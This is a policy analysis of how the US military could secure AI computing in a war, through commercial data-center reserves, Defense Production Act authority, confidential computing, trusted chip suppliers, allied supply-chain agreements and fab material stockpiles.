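The US military has had an arrangement of this kind with airlines since the early 1950s. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise to supply aircraft and crews in an emergency, and in return the government favors them for its peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military can activate the fleet in three stages, from a regional crisis to national mobilization. The airlines still operate their own planes, at rates agreed in advance. The government insures the planes against war damage, which ordinary policies usually exclude.

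The Pentagon last activated the fleet in August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. It called up 18 aircraft from six airlines, and commercial airliners flew more than 420 flights, according to Federal Times' *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies. Why not satellites?* (2023). This was the third activation in about 70 years, so in most years the airlines have had the extra business without the disruption. The Space Force has since drafted a similar scheme for commercial satellites.

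A version for data centers might look like this:

| | Air fleet | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| What the company commits | Aircraft and crews | Accelerators at named sites, with engineers |
| Peacetime reward | Government passenger and cargo business | A share of government cloud contracts |
| Activation | Three stages, by size of crisis | A growing share of the committed machines |
| Preparation | Safety inspections and military standards | Security certification, cleared staff and secure network links |

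In 2021 the airliners carried evacuees between bases outside Afghanistan, while military crews flew the dangerous flights from Kabul. Commercial data centers could likewise take the less sensitive work and leave classified work to government machines. But the Pentagon's shortage seems to be worst on its classified networks, so a useful reserve would probably have to handle classified work too. That work might include processing war plans, which an airline doesn't need to see to move troops.

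### From pandemic research to a military reserve

The idea of a computing reserve began with Covid-19. In March 2020, government laboratories, universities and companies formed a consortium that lent supercomputers to researchers studying the virus. The consortium grew to 43 members with more than 600 petaflops of computing capacity, or 600 quadrillion operations a second, and supported over 100 projects. If the petaflops figure is for the 64-bit arithmetic usual in supercomputing, about 9,000 H100s could match it.

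*National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a Biden White House blueprint from the National Science and Technology Council, proposed making the arrangement permanent and cited the air fleet as a model. A program office would write the rules for activation, sign agreements with the owners of computers, and hold at least one exercise a year. The office and its shared software would cost about $4 million a year. Extra hardware would be the larger expense, because agencies would need an estimated 20 percent more capacity than their normal work required. In peacetime the extra machines would do ordinary research.

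The consortium had improvised, and other scientific projects had to wait while their computers were used for virus research. It also supported only research that could be published, a restriction that the National Science and Technology Council considered inadequate for defense and many other emergencies. A federal group that includes the Defense Department and the Army has continued the planning. Its work includes a December 2024 report on a tabletop exercise and a March 2025 workshop, according to NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research. There is no public sign that the group has signed call-up contracts with the big cloud companies.

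In April 2026, Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University, applied the idea to classified AI work. *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* (Carroll, 2026) proposes letting the military run classified work on commercial GPUs in predefined emergencies, with software keeping it separate from other users' work. Carroll expects this could cut the time needed to retrain an important model from weeks to days. She argues against filling secure government data centers with spare GPUs, because the spares would sit idle between crises, the government would have to compete with commercial buyers for scarce chips, and there might still be too few for a war with China.

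The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve in August 2026. Under this plan, the government would also negotiate access in advance, but it would secure and certify the commercial data centers in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in wartime. SCSP reports that classified workloads grew 89 percent from one month to the next during the Iran war. Calling up existing data centers might add capacity fast enough to meet a jump like that, which no building program can do.

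SCSP's version looks more practical for the next few years. Carroll asks the government to fund research on running classified work in commercial data centers, which suggests the software is not ready for the most sensitive jobs.

### OpenAI's case for government machines

Between those two proposals, OpenAI argued for the opposite approach. In a May 26 letter to congressional leaders, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centers, power and operators that the government controls and keeps ready. Lehane (2026) compares this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and argues that it needs more than one round of funding, because models improve within months and new data centers take much longer to build.

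His example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, it could run OpenAI's o3 model securely when the model became available. This is good evidence for having some secure machines in place beforehand, but weaker evidence for owning enough to cover a wartime peak.

OpenAI would benefit if Congress agreed, because it sells models that could run on the new machines. The letter also promotes its cybersecurity products. And since OpenAI depends on rented data centers, it would presumably rather see the government buy more machines than call up the ones it uses. But the argument for government control doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because a call-up can fail if the contracts are vague, the sites are not certified or the owner objects. The government should probably own enough machines for its daily classified work and reserve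 commercial ones for surges.

### The legal authority

The main American law for calling up private computing is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for materials and services when national defense requires it. An official attaches a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must fill that order before unrated ones and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A company that willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, about what Google pays to rent one GPU for five weeks. Officials can also ask a court to enforce the order.

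Because the Act covers services, it probably covers time on a company's accelerators. But no president seems to have used it to displace a cloud company's customers, so the first attempt could end up in court. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military can't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting that market.

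Priority access does not let the government take the machines. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because no law authorized it.

Title I may also lapse at a bad moment. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, usually for short periods, and let it lapse in October and November 2025. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. It was part of a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The next stopgap could extend the Act again, but as of December 5 Congress had not passed one.

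A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The House bill would limit Title I to addressing declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That may not restrict presidents much, since they declare national emergencies freely and dozens are in force. It could still matter in the weeks before a war, when a president might want the computing without the alarm a declaration would cause.

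The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the Act that never expire, including one on voluntary agreements. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains that these agreements let companies coordinate in ways that antitrust or contract law might otherwise forbid. Shipping companies have used one since the 1990s to commit vessels to the military in stages, much as airlines do with aircraft. Cloud companies could use the same section to plan together who would supply what to a computing reserve. If they also signed ordinary contracts in peacetime, the reserve would not depend on whether Title I was in force when a crisis began.

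### Who pays, and whom?

Under a priority order, the government pays roughly what other customers would pay for the same service. At the $8,400 a month that Google pays SpaceX for each GPU, calling up 14,000 accelerators for two years would cost about $2.8 billion. If the chance of needing them is 3 percent a year, the expected cost is $85 million a year, compared with $207 million to keep the same number in a warehouse. Even if war doubled the rent, the expected cost would be about $170 million a year.

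The true saving would be smaller because companies would want some peacetime reward for joining. Airlines in the air fleet get government business, and the Pentagon's spending on cloud services could serve as a similar reward. Security preparations would also cost money, though accelerators stockpiled in a warehouse would need a secure place to run too.

The displaced customers are a harder problem. The Act protects a company from damages when obeying a government order forces it to break another contract, so a startup that lost its training cluster probably could not sue the cloud company. The startup might have no claim against the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a company that had lost a valuable steel contract because the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. A reserve would be fairer, and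 probably meet less resistance, if cloud companies sold some capacity at a discount to customers who accepted that the military might interrupt their jobs.

### Clearing the machines

Some civilian work is easier to move than other work. Training runs save their progress at intervals, so stopping one loses only the work since the last save. Overnight batch jobs can wait too. A service that answers users immediately has to move to other machines or become slower, and anything a hospital or power company relies on should probably stay where it is.

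The operator then has to remove traces of the previous users. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and destroying the encryption keys makes old data on the drives unreadable. Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls each component, is harder to clean because it survives a restart, and a spy who rented the machine earlier might have tampered with it. After the war, the operator would have to repeat the process to make sure no government secrets remained on the machines.

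Certifying the data centers would take much longer than clearing the machines if the government left it until the war. The Pentagon grades cloud services by impact level, with level 6 for classified data. Its classified data centers are usually on military bases, and only US citizens work in them. Commercial sites may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. KXXV's *Military use and development of data centers*, a local news report from Texas, lists the eight companies with agreements to supply classified networks. They include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which are four of the five largest owners of accelerators. These four already know the rules, but the agreements don't certify their ordinary data centers.

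Restrictions on Chinese-built components could also limit which company data centers a government could use. Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) reports that a House committee voted to ban such components from data centers on military bases. The Army called this an "unworkable standard" that would drive away more than $1.3 billion of private capital. If companies can't meet such a rule in new buildings, the rule would exclude most existing data centers from a reserve.

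### Can software keep classified work apart?

Carroll points out that Google Cloud already uses software controls, rather than separate buildings, to protect sensitive but unclassified government data. A related method, confidential computing, tries to protect data from the cloud company itself. The processor encrypts a customer's data in memory with keys that the company can't read. The chip also produces a signed report of the software it is running, which the customer checks before releasing the key to the data. Nvidia's GPUs have supported this since the H100.

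The method is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign the reports. They could then make an unprotected system, including one with Nvidia GPUs, look protected. A technician working for a foreign intelligence service could try the same attack.

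Carroll concedes that software controls are not foolproof but thinks speed may justify the risk in a crisis. That seems right for information that loses its value within hours, such as the location of a moving vehicle. Her argument is much less convincing for retraining, her main example, because a training set of intercepted messages could reveal how the United States collected them. For retraining on such data, the government would want guards and cleared staff as well as encryption.

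SCSP's alternative is to prepare whole sites in advance, but companies have little commercial reason to do it. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* argues that a company that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind competitors that don't. It proposes that the government help with power and permits for new clusters of at least 5 gigawatts if the companies meet security standards. At about 700 H100s per megawatt, a 5-gigawatt cluster could hold 3.5 million H100s, so even a small certified section could be a large military reserve.

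### Power and military land

A call-up needs no new power plants because the accelerators are already running, but the accelerators have to stay on. A 2025 Texas law requires many new data centers to be able to cut their power use when the grid is in trouble, which could well happen in a war. A reserve of 14,000 H100s needs only about 20 megawatts, so a state could exempt it from such cuts far more easily than it could exempt a whole campus.

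The U.S. Army is trying to get computing and power by leasing land to private companies. *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* names Carlyle, an investment firm, as the developer for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay to build and run the data centers. The Army expects the first capacity at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway in 2029. In March 2026, the parties still had to negotiate the leases.

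*Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) describes the Army's deal as a trade of land for access to computing power. The value of that access will depend on the leases, which should settle how many accelerators the Army gets, how quickly it gets them, and whether it can get more in a war.

In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for power plants, with optional data centers, at nine more sites. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) notes that the Army prefers projects that combine the two and can keep a base supplied for up to 90 days. These sites might become the best part of a reserve because they would have guarded land and their own power, but most are years away.

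### How much could civilians spare?

Diverting 14,000 of the five companies' accelerators would hardly affect their customers. Matching a large Chinese training effort would take 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is still only 1.4 percent of what the companies owned at the end of 2025. But training works best on one large, well-connected cluster, so the government might have to take over most of a single campus from one or two AI developers.

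A cut-off would also make companies less willing to give up accelerators, because they would have planned for far more computing than they had. Many of them would be doing war work themselves, such as designing weapons or defending power grids against hackers, so if the military took accelerators from a cloud company, it might be taking them from its own suppliers. The government would need a list of protected users before the war, much as it already ranks which factories get scarce metals first.

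The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) notes that the Pentagon's main cloud program uses the same commercial power and servers as industry, so a shortage of copper, transformer steel or optical parts would slow both. A commercial reserve therefore adds capacity but gives little protection from a failure that affects the whole industry. When the White House asked for ideas before writing its 2021 blueprint, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that the crisis itself could disrupt the computers in the reserve. The company also thought providers should not be able to opt out once the reserve was operating.

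### Suppliers who contest the terms

An airline in the air fleet knows roughly what it has agreed to do, but an AI company may care a great deal about how the military uses its products. Anthropic, for example, wanted assurances from the Pentagon that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

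The owner of the accelerators and the developer of the model are often different companies, so a reserve needs agreements with both. A priority order could probably make Amazon provide servers, but it is much less clear whether such an order could make a developer remove restrictions from a model or write a new version without them. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by keeping licensed copies of several models on its own systems, with the permitted uses settled in advance. It could also keep an open-weight model ready, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

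Some cloud companies might also object to the government using their machines. Most of the big owners also develop AI, and their employees have protested against military contracts before. A contract with clear terms would at least bring out the objections in peacetime, when the government still had time to find another supplier.

### Attacks on data centers

In March 2026, commercial data centers became targets in a war. Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting did further damage. Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate power and cooling so that customers can survive the loss of one. In the Emirates, the attacks knocked out two of the three zones at about the same time.

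Engineers had designed the zones to survive accidents, which rarely hit several places at once, but an enemy can hit them all. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, which is easy for a company with backups elsewhere but hard for one whose data must stay in the country. A Gulf government that had counted on local commercial machines might have lost them when it needed them.

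Data centers in the continental United States are much safer from missiles than American sites in Japan, South Korea or Guam would be. China could strike some of the continental data centers, but only by accepting a grave risk of nuclear war. It could more easily use hackers or saboteurs. Using commercial machines for military work might also make them lawful targets, since the laws of war generally allow attacks on civilian property that makes an effective contribution to military action.

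The best defense is probably to spread the reserve out. Accelerators running existing models don't all have to be in one place, so the government could reserve 1,000 at each of 14 sites, with each group of 1,000 needing less than 2 megawatts. Spreading out 200,000 accelerators for frontier training would be much harder because they have to exchange data constantly.

### First claim on new accelerators

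A government can call up only the accelerators that companies have already installed, so a call-up depends on who gets new accelerators before a war. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Before exporting advanced accelerators to those countries, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders.

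Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that the company had never deprived American customers to serve others. Microsoft, which competes for the same chips, supported it. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense policy bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. The Commerce Department adopted part of the idea in January 2026, when it set terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. It required exporters to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and it capped the volume at half of what American customers had bought.

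First claim would have helped cloud companies more than the Pentagon, which can already use a priority rating to move ahead of other buyers. The Act might have slightly increased the number of accelerators installed in the United States, and so the number the government could call on later. But American companies were already buying nearly everything they could get during the 2026 shortage, and after a cut-off there would be few new accelerators for anyone to claim.

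## What can trusted suppliers and allied supply chains guarantee?

After a cut-off, new accelerators could come only from factories outside the war zone, most of which would be foreign or need foreign parts. Governments often call acceptable suppliers "trusted", which can mean either that nobody has tampered with the chips or that deliveries will continue. One does not ensure the other, because an honest supplier can still lose its factory and chips that keep arriving may have hidden flaws.

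The Department of Defense's current rule, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), defines trusted microelectronics as chips that work as intended and contain no exploitable weaknesses, whether deliberate or accidental. It separately defines assured access as the ability to guarantee enough chips with the necessary performance. The department has worked to counter tampering for more than 20 years, but its plans for continued supply are much less developed.

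### The Trusted Foundry program

As chipmaking moved to Asia, American officials worried that a foreign factory could add malicious circuits to a chip or steal a secret design. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry program, with IBM as the only leading-edge supplier. Officials vetted the people and processes at each step, and suppliers needed security clearances for their buildings and staff.

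By August 2014 there were 64 trusted suppliers, but only IBM had leading-edge technology that met the Pentagon's needs, according to Mak's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the Government Accountability Office. Mak found that the trusted supplier strategy addressed malicious content and the protection of secrets, but not the risk of relying on one company. In October 2014 IBM announced that it was leaving chip manufacturing. Its fabs went to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was an Abu Dhabi state fund. GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nm in 2018, according to Blessing's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

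The program was already well behind by then. Merritt's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (2017) put the limit of the program's one advanced fab at 32 nm. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives 90 nm as the best node available for a military AI chip at about that time. The two figures may refer to different plants or levels of security, but both trail the 7 nm chips that TSMC began making in 2018.

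Small orders were the underlying problem. The National Academies report explains that the armed forces buy many kinds of chips in small numbers, and that even raising an order from 10,000 to 100,000 units would not support a modern design. If a wafer yields 27 good dies, as estimated earlier for a large accelerator die, 100,000 dies would take about 3,700 wafers. A fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month could make those in less than four days and would need other customers for the rest of the year.

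The program still exists, and GlobalFoundries won a third ten-year contract in 2023, worth $3.1 billion (I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*). The 82 facilities now accredited supply only 2 percent of the chips the Pentagon buys, according to *Warfighter Advantage* (2025), a study by students at the Eisenhower School, the military's college for resource strategy. These suppliers are useful for radars and missiles, but none can make the logic die of a current AI accelerator.

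### Testing in place of vetted factories

In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The Pentagon would instead assume that no chip is safe until someone has checked it, a "zero trust" approach that would let the military buy from commercial fabs. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) describes the method, called quantifiable assurance. Engineers estimate the threats to a chip, plan measures against them and justify any remaining risk. Evaluators then check the analysis and the plan.

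The change was slow. The Pentagon missed a January 2021 legal deadline for new security standards, and the NSA declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its staff and facilities in time. In 2022 another senior official objected that nobody had yet proved the method gave enough protection.

Testing also has a basic limit. The most thorough way to compare a finished chip with its design is to remove its layers one at a time and photograph them, which destroys the chip. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the chips in a delivery and engineers take apart n of them, then

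chance of picking at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are bad, engineers have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including a bad one. An attacker who changed the pattern that the fab prints on every wafer would alter every chip, so a single sample would be enough if the engineers noticed the change among billions of transistors.

The Pentagon now combines testing with vetted suppliers. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* sets three levels of assurance, based on how badly the country would suffer if a system failed and how much that system depends on the chip. In August 2026 the agency added guidance for custom chips. Rambus, which sells chip security technology, says programs must still use accredited suppliers where the rules require them, and then assess the risks in any steps those suppliers don't cover.

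These rules mainly cover chips that the military has ordered to its own design, so they matter less for a war reserve of accelerators. The Eisenhower School notes that most commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt from the trusted sourcing requirement, and an Nvidia accelerator is one of those products. For accelerators, the government relies largely on the manufacturers' own controls and on whatever tests it runs after delivery. Buying a mass-produced model offers some protection, because a saboteur at the fab would not know which dies were going to the military. The risk is probably greater later, when workers assemble servers and load firmware for a known customer.

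### Secure Enclave

The Pentagon has turned to Intel for leading-edge custom chips. The RAMP-C program, which began in 2021, helped defense contractors and commercial companies design and test chips on Intel's 18A process. Intel announced in 2026 that it had completed the program and that customers could move to Secure Enclave, which is meant to make such chips in volume under tight security.

Secure Enclave is worth up to $3 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's commercial grant fell from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion because Congress required the money for Secure Enclave to come from the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking. Critics cited by the Eisenhower School doubt that military orders can keep a secure plant busy. Intel could use the remaining capacity in its fabs for its own commercial products, but its foundry still has few outside customers.

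Moving from 12 nm to 18A is a big improvement, but the Pentagon still depends on a single company, as it did with IBM. Secure Enclave also does not provide a source of Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia's agreement with Intel covers custom CPUs and PC chips and does not commit Nvidia to manufacturing any of its own chips at Intel. Moving an accelerator design from TSMC to Intel would probably take more than a year, so a government that wanted this option in a war would have to pay for the redesign in peacetime. Intel's American fabs also need imported machines and materials.

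### Pax Silica

The main diplomatic effort to keep those supplies coming is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the seven founding signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The Netherlands, Germany and the European Union joined that year, along with countries that matter more for minerals or shipping, such as Chile, Kazakhstan and Panama. Taiwan attended the founding summit as a guest.

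Pax Silica's founding declaration, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, is cautiously worded. The signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" ways to secure supply chains and "intend" to cooperate more closely. For AI technology, they will "endeavour to provide access to trusted partners", which is the closest the declaration comes to promising supply. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, calls the declaration non-binding and finds no new semiconductor policy in it.

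On November 15, 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. It calls protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on "safe harbors" and security hubs (Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026)). The declaration refers to AI as "super intelligence", the US government's new name for it. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* reports that the signatories will draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains to protect, and that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon after.

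Some of this could help in a war. A joint list would show which factories the members most need to defend or duplicate. The planned Pax Pass scheme would pre-approve AI-related shipments passing through Panama and process them faster (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). CNAS sees a role for Pax Silica in coordinating allies as they build a more resilient chip supply.

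But neither declaration requires any member to ship anything, hold stocks or share supplies in a shortage. By contrast, the 1974 treaty behind the International Energy Agency requires members that import oil to hold emergency stocks, now equal to 90 days of net imports, and sets rules for sharing oil when supplies fall by 7 percent. Pax Silica so far has no shared reserves or supply insurance, though Elcano suggests it could add them.

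Elcano also expects that in a crisis the United States would put allies before "clients", the countries that simply buy American technology. That is a plausible guess, but it doesn't settle which ally would come first. In March 2020 Germany restricted exports of medical masks even to other members of the European Union, whose agreements are far stronger than Pax Silica. Cytera, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that Pax Silica still needs to spell out its partners' responsibilities.

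A firmer alliance would not necessarily solve this. *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies* (Hsu and Reynolds, 2024) proposes one modeled on both NATO and the North American free trade agreement. The alliance would coordinate supply chains, speed up visas for engineers and give allies early notice of new export rules, but the outline includes no duty to supply. The Pentagon has security of supply arrangements with Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others, in which each government agrees to ask its companies to put the other's defense orders first, but the companies' commitments are generally voluntary. Such requests might be enough to secure a few thousand accelerators or their memory, but almost certainly not the hundreds of thousands that commercial companies would want.

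### What an American fab buys from abroad

The Hoover Institution expects the United States to remain heavily dependent on partners for materials, components and production steps even if it succeeds in bringing chipmaking home. ASML's EUV machines are the best-known example. The company makes fewer than 60 a year, according to the Eisenhower School, and they depend on mirrors from Zeiss and high-powered lasers from Trumpf, both made in Germany.

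Japanese companies make nearly all EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafer, and one of them, Tokyo Electron, makes nearly all the machines that apply it. Japanese companies also lead in blank wafers and in the blank plates for EUV masks, which carry the chip's pattern. Another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes the insulating film in the substrates under most large processors.

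| Input | Main foreign sources | How well it stores |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with German optics and lasers | Spare parts keep for years; spare machines are too scarce and expensive |
| Photoresist | Japan | Usually less than a year |
| Blank wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | A year or more, with cleaning if necessary |
| Coating machines, mask blanks | Japan | Parts and blanks keep for years |
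| Ultra-pure acids and solvents | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany | Months |
| HBM | South Korea | Years, but it fits only certain accelerators |
| Film for package substrates | Japan | Months in cold storage |
| Gallium, germanium, rare earths | China | Almost indefinitely |

The Eisenhower School says China makes nearly all the world's high-purity sulfuric acid and isopropyl alcohol. That share seems too high for the grades that leading-edge fabs use, since German, Japanese and Taiwanese companies make them too. Such disagreements are common because the data are poor. Akimitsu cites research showing that companies are more exposed to foreign shocks than measurements indicate, because the measurements miss their suppliers' suppliers. A fab in Arizona might buy a chemical from an American distributor without knowing that a single plant in Japan makes the main ingredient.

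### How long could a fab run on its stocks?

A fab stops when it runs out of the first input it cannot do without. If Sᵢ is the stock of input i and uᵢ the amount the fab uses each day,

days of production = the smallest value of Sᵢ / uᵢ

A year's supply of wafers is therefore useless to a fab with only six weeks of photoresist.

No chipmaker publishes these figures for a leading-edge fab, but past disruptions give some idea of them. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running on stocks and other sources, and Japan approved its first shipment under the new rules about a month later. In March 2022 the war in Ukraine stopped production at the two companies that made about half the world's chip-grade neon. Chipmakers kept working by using their stocks, recycling neon and buying from other suppliers.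 Both cases suggest that fabs usually have at least several weeks' supply of important materials, but some foreign suppliers kept delivering throughout both disruptions.

Losing service visits would hurt an established plant more slowly than a new one. When American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, in 2018, its new fab stalled before mass production. After a similar withdrawal in 2022, the established fab of another Chinese company, YMTC, kept running. EUV machines need more attention than the equipment in either fab, because tin from their light source gradually dirties a mirror that technicians must replace. TSMC has shown that some maintenance can wait, but if a fab waits too long, yields fall and machines begin to break down.

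A well-stocked American fab could probably run at full output for one to three months without foreign chemicals, and perhaps for several more without foreign service engineers if it had the parts. Having those engineers live nearby would help. The Hoover Institution reports that TSMC blames perhaps half the extra cost of running an American fab on the lack of local spare equipment, service firms and workers who can keep the machines running well.

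A government could also make the chemicals last longer by reducing output. If a fab that normally makes 30,000 wafers a month cut output to 6,000 and made only accelerators, a two-month supply of photoresist would last ten months, which is about its shelf life. At 27 large dies per wafer, the fab would still produce around 160,000 dies a month. That is far more than the Pentagon would need to run a system like Maven, so memory and packaging would probably limit production long before logic did.

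### When does buying from several countries beat producing at home?

The economists Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier examined this choice in *Supply Chain Resilience* (2023). In their model, a company can buy an essential input from a cheaper foreign supplier, a safer domestic one or more than one source, and disruptions can hit a single supplier or a whole country. Companies may spend too little on backups, but they may also spend too much, because part of a company's profit in a shortage comes from customers it takes from competitors. The right policy therefore depends on the market and isn't always a subsidy for domestic production. The model is about commercial goods and leaves out the military value of chips, which adds to the case for spending more.

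To illustrate the effect of shared risks, suppose each foreign supplier has a 3 percent chance of being cut off in a given year, and a home plant has a 1 percent chance of stopping.

| Source of supply | Chance of losing all of it in a year |
|---|---|
| One foreign country | 3% |
| A home plant | 1% |
| Two foreign countries with independent risks | 0.09% |
| Two foreign countries, with a 2% chance of a war that stops both | 2% |
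| One foreign country and a home plant, with independent risks | 0.03% |

Two independent foreign suppliers are much safer than a single home plant, provided each can produce enough to replace the other. But if the chance of a war that stops both is more than about 1 percent, the home plant is safer. The best combination in the table is one foreign supplier and one home plant, though it could be the most expensive.

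The calculation works only if the countries are alternatives to each other. A fab that needs machines from the Netherlands, lasers from Germany, photoresist from Japan and memory from South Korea cannot do without any of the four suppliers. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent, so adding countries in this way increases the risk. Much of the allied supply chain works like this, as does a "home" plant that imports its essential inputs.

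Developing real alternatives to a dominant supplier takes time. In 2010 China blocked exports of rare earth metals to Japan, and the price of two of them rose by almost 1,300 percent, according to the Eisenhower School. Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and over roughly a decade cut China's share of its rare earth supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. This was a success, but Japan still depended on China for most of its rare earths. Elcano expects similar dependence to last at least ten years in the supply chains that Pax Silica covers.

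### What can countries without leading-edge fabs secure?

A country that is the only source of an essential input has some bargaining power even if it makes no advanced chips. How much it has depends on how quickly a stoppage would hurt its customers and how easily they could retaliate.

The Netherlands, for example, could stop fabs from expanding at the leading edge by blocking sales of ASML's machines. But installed machines would keep working for some time, so a block would take months or years to have its full effect. The United States also has leverage over ASML because the company makes the light source for its EUV machines in California. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica while its trade minister was in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older machines in China (IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML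 export control row* (2026)). Joining gave the Dutch another place to argue their case but did not settle the dispute.

Suppliers of memory and chemicals can apply pressure faster. If South Korea stopped selling HBM, packaging lines abroad would run short within weeks or months. South Korea has leading-edge fabs, but its companies buy most of their accelerators from Nvidia, so it could use memory to bargain for them. It is unlikely to push very hard, because it relies on the United States for defense against North Korea.

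Sole suppliers could, for example, ask for a contract that reserves a fixed number of accelerators for their governments in an emergency, which would be more useful than a seat at a summit. They would have to negotiate it before a war, while they could still offer future deliveries in return. WITA, writing before the European Union joined Pax Silica, called Europe "indispensable in practice, peripheral in form". Membership has improved Europe's formal standing but has not guaranteed it any accelerators.

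India has no comparable monopoly and was not a founding member of Pax Silica, but it joined within months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the State Department has always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than semiconductors. This makes it easier for a country to contribute in other ways. India has engineers and a huge market, the United Arab Emirates has capital, and Qatar has helium.

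For most countries, the safest option is to buy accelerators early and put them to work, as South Korea has done. A military with a tenth of Maven's peak workload would need at most 1,400 H100s, based on the earlier high estimate. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $56 million, not including servers and a building. Renting the same capacity from an American cloud company would be easier, but in a war Washington could use a priority order to move its own work ahead of a foreign customer's.

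A country near a likely war zone could also keep its accelerators somewhere safer. Since the late 2010s, Estonia has kept copies of important government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, with legal protection similar to an ordinary embassy's. A government could place a few hundred accelerators abroad on the same terms, but would need a working cable or satellite link to use them.

### If the war reached Japan and South Korea

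Japan and South Korea host American forces that China might attack in a war over Taiwan. North Korea might also take the opportunity to strike South Korea, where the main memory fabs are within about 150 kilometers of the border. The two countries' risks are therefore closely linked to Taiwan's, as in the fourth row of the table above.

| War zone | HBM production | Logic production outside the war zone |
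|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Samsung and SK Hynix continue; Micron loses part of its output | United States, South Korea and Ireland |
| Taiwan and Japan | South Korean fabs continue until Japanese materials run out | The same countries, limited by the same materials |
| Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | Almost none outside China | United States and Ireland, mostly on stocks |

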